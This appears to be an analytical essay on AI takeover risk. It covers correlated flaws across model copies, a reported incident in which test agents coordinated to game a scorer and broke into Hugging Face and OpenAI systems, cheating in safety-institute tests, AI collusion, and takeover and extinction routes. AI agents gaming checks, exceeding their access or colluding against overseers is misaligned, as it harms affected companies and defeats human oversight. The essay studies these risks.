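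All copies of a model share any hidden flaw or aim it has. This might come from training that accidentally rewarded the wrong behavior, or from someone tampering with the model. Testing might miss it if the model behaved well until a particular event, and every copy could then react on the same day.

Using several models changes this risk in two ways. Suppose nine governments each rely on one model, and each model has a 10% chance of having a hidden hostile aim. The table compares the case where all nine use the same model with the case where they are split evenly among three models.

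| Models in use | Chance that all nine governments have a hostile AI | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Three, with unrelated risks | 0.1% | 27% |
| Three, with half of each model's risk from a common source | 5% | 19% |

More suppliers make it less likely that every government has a hostile AI but more likely that at least one does. This is a good tradeoff if any unaffected government can reverse a takeover, but a worse one if a single captured government could threaten the rest with nuclear weapons. The last row also suggests that buying from three companies gives much less protection if all three make the same mistake in training.

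There is some evidence that AI models from different companies make similar mistakes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes AISI tests of three OpenAI models and two Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. All five broke the rules in some runs, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

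The similarity fits abramdemski's argument, in the discussion of Buterin's essay, that even hundreds of leading AI companies would all train on similar data with similar methods. However, cheating on a test is very different from plotting against a government, and two models that both cheat won't necessarily do so at the same moment.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centers and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties, mainly to prevent a few people or states from gaining extreme power. This policy would protect against a hidden flaw in a model only if those parties used models with different origins.

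### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models' cyber skills by giving separate tasks to tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that can take actions on a computer. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test and intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents began communicating through a shared service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within about five days. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

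No person had told the agents to cooperate. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they wanted to trick the program that scored their work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. OpenAI also found that agents adopted one another's goals too readily. One agent recognized that an action was unauthorized but went ahead after another posted its approval.

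The incident is strong evidence that hundreds of AI agents can organize themselves against their operator's rules, and that the operator can fail to notice. One OpenAI team had seen signs of similar behavior in late May, but the company did not discover the agents' activity until July 19, eleven days after the July message board appeared. OpenAI believes its current monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

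It is much weaker evidence about a takeover. The agents compromised two companies' systems, but neither METR nor OpenAI describes any contest with an army or a government. Their goal was a passing score, and the check they were trying to evade did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were also not fully united, since some refused to take part and others got in one another's way.

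The agents could coordinate because they were all running for one company and could reach the same internal service. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and an unreleased OpenAI model for most of the rest. Copies of one model in the American and Japanese governments might not share a service like this, and would then need another way to communicate. If both governments rented computers from the same cloud company, they might accidentally provide one.

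METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, which makes its findings more credible. But its investigators spent only six days at the company and relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, and METR describes those systems as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

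### Would AIs from rival companies side with one another?

At Hugging Face, the two models came from the same developer. If AIs from different developers cooperated, as the American and Chinese ones do in AI 2027, governments that had chosen different suppliers could still fail together.

In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Lukas Finnveden feared that AIs might overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. He thought that AIs far more capable than people would probably find some way to communicate. He also thought that another AI might credibly offer them a large share of all future resources, and doubted that people would.

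One reply was that an AI could gain more by siding with people than by joining a conspiracy. The plan would fail if just one conspirator reported the others. People could openly offer a reward for doing so and back the offer with courts and contracts that they intended to keep using. A conspiring AI would be asking its partners to trust it while it was already lying and breaking the law. Revolutionary movements often turn on themselves for similar reasons, once they have destroyed the rules that made people keep agreements.

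The reward might not have to be enormous. An AI that valued each extra unit of resources less than the one before could be satisfied with a modest share, which a few people with enough money could offer without waiting for all of humanity to agree. Finnveden had in mind an AI that always wanted more, which would be much harder to buy off.

He accepted that deals were worth offering but did not expect them to prevent a takeover reliably. Even if a generous offer could stop a takeover, he thought it less than 50% likely that people would make one. The AIs also might not need to trust one another if they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. And if several AIs accused one another, people might be unable to tell which was telling the truth. The other participant answered that some evidence would be easy to understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy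 itself out of its developer's control. A careful conspirator would avoid leaving such evidence, but doing so would rule out some of its plans.

Much depends on whether people believe an informer. If five AIs each had an independent 20% chance of reporting the plan, the chance that at least one did so would be 67%. If people believed each report only half the time, the chance that they believed at least one would be 41%. Similar training would make the five less independent and could lower both figures.

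AIs from rival companies are not known to have conspired against people, so this remains a dispute about incentives. The Hugging Face incident gives each side a little support. Agents cooperated readily, which favors Finnveden, but some refused on ethical grounds and a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. OpenAI does not mention any agent alerting its staff, although the agents may have had no obvious way to do so.

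### Electricity, payments, fuel and food

Centers that share no software or AI can still depend on the same power grid or trade route. Of these, the power grid links neighboring countries most tightly. On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds of each other, and some areas had no power until the next morning. Both countries belong to a grid that covers most of continental Europe, but automatic equipment cut the link to France and kept the blackout from spreading much further. Grid links also helped Spain recover, because France and Morocco supplied power for the restart.

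Communications networks can also have a hidden shared point of failure. In March 2024, damage to at least four undersea cables off West Africa disrupted the internet in several countries, with Ivory Coast, Liberia, Ghana and Nigeria among the worst affected. The cables had different owners, but they ran close enough together for one event to break them.

Payment networks cover much greater distances, though governments have found ways to stop depending on them. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Visa and Mastercard suspended their operations in Russia. Cards from Russian banks kept working inside the country because Russia had built its own domestic payment system after earlier sanctions, but foreign purchases became much harder. A state without such a system would have had trouble with everyday trade within days.

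Countries far from each other can depend on the same sources of fuel and food. About a fifth of the oil the world consumed in 2024 passed through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the two countries supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports, and world food prices reached a record that March. Stocks give governments time to adjust, and members of the International Energy Agency that import oil have agreed to hold at least 90 days of net imports. Wheat buyers could also turn to other exporters.

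The evidence that these shortages cross borders is very strong, but they usually weaken governments gradually and leave most of them able to act. Losing several necessities at once would be more serious, because fuel pumps need electricity, farms need fuel and importers need a way to pay. It would also hurt an AI that still needed human workers and the public power grid. Until a hostile AI can supply itself, it therefore has less to gain from attacking shared necessities than from attacking shared software.

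### What keeps centers apart

Political rivalry did more than technical planning to limit the CrowdStrike failure. BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown* explains that few organizations in China use CrowdStrike, partly because the company had been outspoken about Chinese cyber threats. Chinese companies also dominate the country's cloud services, and a local partner runs Microsoft's cloud service there separately from its global network. The disruption in China was mostly at foreign businesses such as international hotels. Russia and Iran, which sanctions had cut off from many American suppliers, reported no disruption.

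China and Russia have just over half of the world's stockpiled nuclear warheads and about 19% of its military spending, so a failure that doesn't affect them leaves a great deal of human power intact. But distrust between governments also makes them slower to warn one another.

Having different suppliers also protected organizations within the countries that were hit. The update did not affect computers running macOS or Linux, and Tully and colleagues detected no disruption at about two thirds of the hospitals they studied. But keeping two systems costs more, and staff have to know how to use both.

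Manual methods worked for short periods. Airlines in India wrote boarding passes by hand, and staff at Charleroi Airport in Belgium checked passengers in manually with little delay. Hospitals had a harder time. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without their usual systems, and that medical errors become more likely when they do. Manual methods also depend on people who remember them, so they would offer less protection if AI did the work long enough for people to forget.

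Offline systems are harder to reach, and Haigh advises organizations to disconnect anything that does not need the internet, keep tested backups and practice running critical services while they repair the rest. Isolation has not always worked. Stuxnet reached a site with no internet connection, and the agents at OpenAI found a way to communicate through a shared service that its engineers had overlooked. The handwritten letters on British submarines are safer in this respect because software cannot alter them.

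No event has yet tested separation between AI suppliers the way the CrowdStrike outage tested the use of separate software. China's use of its own models would probably protect it from a faulty update to an American one. It might not protect against a fault caused by the way all developers train their models. The five models that AISI caught cheating were all American, so that finding does not show whether Chinese models share such a fault.

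## The reach needed to kill nearly everyone, compared

Killing nearly everyone is a different task from taking control. If every government were disabled on the same day, billions of people could still be alive. An AI could take control while ignoring most of them, but to exterminate humanity it would have to reach the last group able to continue the species. How hard it is to kill nearly everyone therefore depends heavily on what "nearly" means.

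### How many people each threshold leaves

The world has about 8.2 billion people, so even a very high death rate can leave a large population.

| Share killed | People left | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million | The world's population at some point in the eighteenth century |
| 99% | 82 million | The population of Germany |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | The population of the Solomon Islands |
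| More than 99.9999% | Under 5,000 | A small town |

Raising the death toll from 99% to 99.99% of humanity would add about 81 million deaths to the more than 8 billion before them. Those 81 million would be people who had survived everything so far. Some would have been lucky, but many would live in remote places or have had time to prepare. The number of deaths remaining is therefore a poor guide to how hard they would be to cause.

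*The Extinction Tournament* describes a contest in which experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, estimated the chances of two kinds of disaster. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the population to below 5,000. Perhaps no event in recorded history would count even as a catastrophe. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over several decades. The Second World War killed 3% to 4% in six years. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that extinction would require events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened, and that any estimate of its likelihood is therefore deeply uncertain.

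An AI could also overlook very few people and still meet the 5,000 threshold. Easter Island alone has about 8,000 people, so an AI that killed everyone else on Earth would still leave too many survivors. The survivors' prospects would depend on where they lived. If 5,000 people survived at random, there would be one for every 1.6 million alive today, or about six in a city of ten million. Most would probably never find enough others to form a lasting community, but 5,000 people on one island might form one.

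Another forecasting project used a threshold between the two. According to *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, it counted "unrecoverable collapse" alongside extinction. Collapse meant that either the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. One million survivors would mean that 99.988% of people had died, and $1 trillion is about 1% of what the world produced in 2022. Neither test would cover disempowerment that left a large, prosperous population alive.

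Forecasters in the tournament thought AI was much less likely to cause extinction than catastrophe before 2100. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of catastrophe and a 0.38% chance of extinction, or about a fifth as likely. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%, or a quarter as likely. The two groups disagreed about how likely either outcome was, and discussion did not change their minds. The forecasts date from 2022, so the percentages may be out of date.

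### RAND's attempt to find a route to extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examines whether an AI that tried to kill every human could succeed, leaving aside whether it would want to. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. Because the team was looking only for human extinction, a scenario in which civilization collapsed but some people survived would not have disproved the hypothesis.

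A RAND report examined nuclear war, disease and the mass release of greenhouse gases. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusions.

| Route | RAND's verdict | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | People are too numerous and dispersed |
| Disease | Unclear whether extinction is likely, but impossible to rule out | Isolated communities |
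| Climate-altering gases | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Hiding a very large industrial effort |

Vermeer expects that some people would survive and could restore the species even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. But the same war could destroy most of the governments and armies able to resist an AI, which would achieve much of what it needs to disempower humanity.

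In his article, Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, which is a firmer claim than the one in the report. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually be enough to revive the species. He considers isolated communities the main limit. People who learned of such a deadly disease would cut themselves off, and the AI would need another way to reach them.

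Isolation matters more to the number of survivors than the last fraction of a percent of lethality. Suppose a disease infected everyone except an isolated 5% of the world's population and killed 99.99% of those infected. About 410 million people would escape infection and fewer than 800,000 would survive it, so making the disease completely lethal would barely change the total number of survivors.

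The team came closest to disproving its hypothesis with the gas route. But an AI would have to direct industry on a huge scale and hide its purpose and effects from everyone who might object. An AI that could do both would already have neutralized many governments, at least by deceiving them. So this route gives little reason to think that an AI could exterminate humanity without first gaining a great deal of control.

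RAND lists four things that an AI would need for any of the three routes:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The team concludes that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these. The last one is the hardest to combine with the rest, because the AI would still have to deal with the isolated communities after the people who kept its electricity on had died. An AI that aimed for control instead would need persuasion at least as much, but it could manage with much less direct control of physical systems, because people could operate them on its behalf. It would not need to survive without people.

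RAND also concludes that extinction is not plausible unless somebody intends it. Soares disagrees because he expects an AI indifferent to people to kill them for the resources they use. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different situations. RAND's scenarios begin in a world that people still run, where others would notice and resist an accidental slide toward extinction. Soares is mainly concerned with what happens after an AI has won, when nobody could stop it.

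The study's main weakness is that it covers only three fields. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the team gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to these fields. Vermeer and his colleagues were trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they were. A reader replied that even such an AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the Observatory should have offered a counterexample. The request is reasonable, but the lack of a published counterexample proves little, because anyone with a convincing one would have good reason not to publish it. The study is therefore much less informative about extinction in general than about the three routes it examined.

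### The surrender after Rotterdam

The Observatory's more important objection is that RAND studied the wrong task. Those who seize power do it by showing enough strength to make further resistance look pointless, and they seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.013% of the Dutch population of nine million, and led the Netherlands to surrender. The same share of the world's 8.2 billion people would be just over a million. After the surrender, the AI could kill everyone else whenever it liked, by any method.

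The Observatory adds that an AI might need less force than that, because it could prevent resistance by influencing what people believe through the media or by paying them to do what it wanted. One reader complained that this unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately chosen to study extinction. That is a fair defense of the study, but if control makes extinction easier later, a study that leaves control out will probably underestimate the danger.

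The 0.013% figure is too low even for the Netherlands, because about 2,300 Dutch soldiers also died in the five days of fighting, which brings the total to around 0.04%. The army was already close to defeat when the bombers came, and Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next. The surrender therefore depended on a believable threat of further attacks as much as on the deaths so far.

The surrender neutralized only part of the Dutch state. The queen and her ministers had already left for London. They kept control of most of the merchant fleet, much of the navy and the colonies, including the oil of the Dutch East Indies until Japan conquered the islands in 1942. Under the tests of separate command and location, the Netherlands had a second center of power that the bombing did not hit.

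Most importantly, the Netherlands was only one center of power among many. Britain kept fighting, and the Soviet Union and the United States entered the war in 1941. Allied troops freed much of the southern Netherlands in the autumn of 1944, and the German forces in the rest of the country surrendered in May 1945. The Dutch resistance could not have freed the country alone. Germany had gained control of the Netherlands with little effort, but it could keep that control only by neutralizing the other centers, which it failed to do.

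Other countries endured far greater losses before surrendering, or never surrendered. Japan surrendered in 1945 after about 4% of its people had died. The Soviet Union lost around 27 million people, roughly one in seven, and won. Denmark, by contrast, surrendered within hours of being invaded in April 1940, after losing very few soldiers. The share of a population an attacker must kill to defeat a state depends on the state's size, its allies and what its leaders expect to happen next, so multiplying the Dutch figure by the world's population gives a misleading total.

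The German occupation of the Netherlands gives the Observatory's second claim stronger support. About 140,000 Jews lived there in 1940, and the Germans and their collaborators murdered some 102,000 of them, nearly three quarters. The Germans relied on population registers and on the cooperation of Dutch officials and police. Only a tiny fraction of the country's people had died in the military defeat, but the defeat exposed Jews to killing on a scale that would have been impossible while the state could protect them.

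Control would also give an AI time to search repeatedly, which would make refuges less protective. If fifty separate communities could each restore the species, and the AI had a 99% chance of finding and killing each one, it would have a 61% chance of eliminating all fifty in one search. A second, independent search with the same odds would raise that to 99.5%. Refuges protect humanity best against a single disaster, or against an opponent that stops functioning before it can search again.

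### Which task is harder?

| | Control with most people alive | Extermination |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI must reach | Every center that could end its control or rebuild the means to do so | Every group that could continue the species |
| How many targets | Nine nuclear-armed states and some 170 militaries, many of which depend on one another | 8.2 billion people, including those in the remotest communities |
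| Whether one survivor undoes success | Yes, if a center can act or rebuild before the AI finds it | Yes, if a group is large enough to reproduce; a lone person does not matter |
| Whether the AI's own supplies survive | Yes, while people keep running power stations and chip plants | Only if machines can replace those people |
| How long the effort must last | Indefinitely | Until the last viable group is gone |

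One argument that control is easier than killing nearly everyone is that it involves fewer targets. If an AI deceived or won over the relatively few people who can order a nuclear launch, command a large army or shut down a major data center, most of the world's population might never be able to resist. People would also keep its electricity on in the meantime.

However, the few centers that matter for control are the ones best able to fight back. They have armies, intelligence services and experts who could investigate an AI's behavior, and the AI must keep control of all of them after it has won. Extermination would end the danger that survivors might build a rival system. It might also bypass some defenses, since a disease can kill soldiers without defeating their army. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on decisive strategic advantage also makes the point that dominating the world may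 be much harder than destroying it.

The second argument needs a qualification. Extermination is itself a way to disempower humanity, since dead people cannot decide their future, so disempowering humanity by some means can never be harder than exterminating it. Keeping control of people while they are alive could still be harder than killing them.

Whether control or killing is easier probably depends on how capable the AI is. Control is easier for an AI that depends on human workers. Killing might become easier once the AI could support itself with machines but could not yet watch everyone. A much stronger AI could probably do either, and people's survival would depend on its goals.

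More independent centers should lower the chance of an AI takeover by making control harder. But at the middle stage, an AI that could support itself might kill more people because it could not otherwise make them harmless. More centers could then mean fewer takeovers but more deaths in those that succeeded. This is not a good argument for having fewer centers, since surrendering early would leave everyone dependent on the AI's goodwill.

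### How many people would die in a takeover?

Estimates of the death toll are judgments, not measurements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that no scientific method can determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and that "doom" means extinction to some people but the collapse of civilization to others. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, gives unusually clear estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He estimates that if AIs took over against their developers' intentions, about 50% of people would die and there would be about a 25% chance of extinction. The 50% is an average across outcomes ranging from very few deaths to no survivors.

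He defines takeover as such AIs seizing effectively all power by means other than deals with people that the AIs mostly keep. His definition of death includes altering people without their consent, either so drastically that they become someone else or in a way they would consider as bad as dying. He counts extinction at any time within 300 years of the takeover. His figures are therefore not estimates of how many people an AI would kill while fighting for control.

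He considers three causes of death separately.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | His other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth by AIs after they take over | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| AIs that actively want to kill or alter people | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, or keeping power afterwards | 5%, if industrial growth has not already caused extinction | About 25% of people die on average |
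| All causes together | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

The takeover itself is the cause of death most closely related to the number of centers. Greenblatt thinks it could kill most people or almost nobody. He expects a higher death toll if the AIs are weaker, because they would be less confident of winning with so many opponents alive. Earlier failed attempts could also kill many people. But killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a while.

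Industrial growth accounts for more of the expected deaths. If AIs expanded factories and energy production without limit, they could make the planet uninhabitable for people even if they had no ill will toward them. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would delay this growth by less than a month and probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually have, so even a very slight motive to spare people could be enough. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have such a motive, either because they cared a little about people or because some other civilization might later reward them. He allows about a 15% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for example because rival AIs were racing one another. The chance that people are spared is therefore about 72% (85% × 85%), which he raises slightly because some AIs might not want rapid growth. This leaves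 about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity.

Much of this depends on whether an AI that cares slightly about people would give up resources to save them. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader pointed out that a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends all the money on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Likewise, an AI with a slight preference for saving people might always prefer whatever else it could do with the resources, since a billionth of everything it could reach might still be a whole galaxy. Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI that would actually give up that billionth. He wrote that even fairly calculating people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. Another reader thought this reluctance was a human trait that a superintelligence was unlikely to share.

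A reader of the Redwood version accepted most of Greenblatt's reasoning but gave at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little. Using that figure in the same calculation would raise the chance of mass death from industrial growth from about 25% to at least 85%. The result therefore depends heavily on a guess about an AI's motives, and counting centers of power cannot improve that guess.

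Levin, writing on LessWrong about Greenblatt's estimates, thinks intermediate death tolls are unlikely. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or a few people surviving in zoo-like captivity. These figures include futures in which no AI takes over. If an AI does take over, he estimates that about 89% of people would die on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

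One of his reasons is that people would fight back if an AI's factories were ruining the planet, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to eliminate them. He also expects protection to fail suddenly. Armies and hospitals can keep deaths low for a long time, but deaths can rise very quickly once they are overwhelmed. Finally, he expects some hostile AIs to behave irrationally, so they might not spare people even if keeping them alive would take few resources.

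Levin also compares the problem to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of the fatal ones, about half kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. This comparison is weaker than his other arguments because everyone on an airliner is in one place, while humanity is spread over many countries with their own food supplies, borders and armed forces.

His 89% also seems to leave out takeovers that kill few people. You get the same figure from the 29% and 8% outcomes alone if you assume that half of humanity dies in the latter, so everything in the 63% group counts as no takeover. But an AI could gain lasting control while killing less than 1% of people, as the Observatory expects. If such takeovers made up 10 of those 63 percentage points, the average death toll across all takeovers would fall to about 70% of humanity.

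How much outcomes cluster at the extremes depends largely on whether human centers would fail together. If nine centers were independent and an AI had a 50% chance of destroying each one, the chance that it destroyed all or none would be only 0.4%. If a single weakness decided the fate of all nine, the AI would destroy either all or none. Levin's expectation is therefore more convincing if governments come to use the same AI and infrastructure. It could also hold if they stayed separate, because an AI that had destroyed half of them would still have armed opponents and a strong motive to continue.
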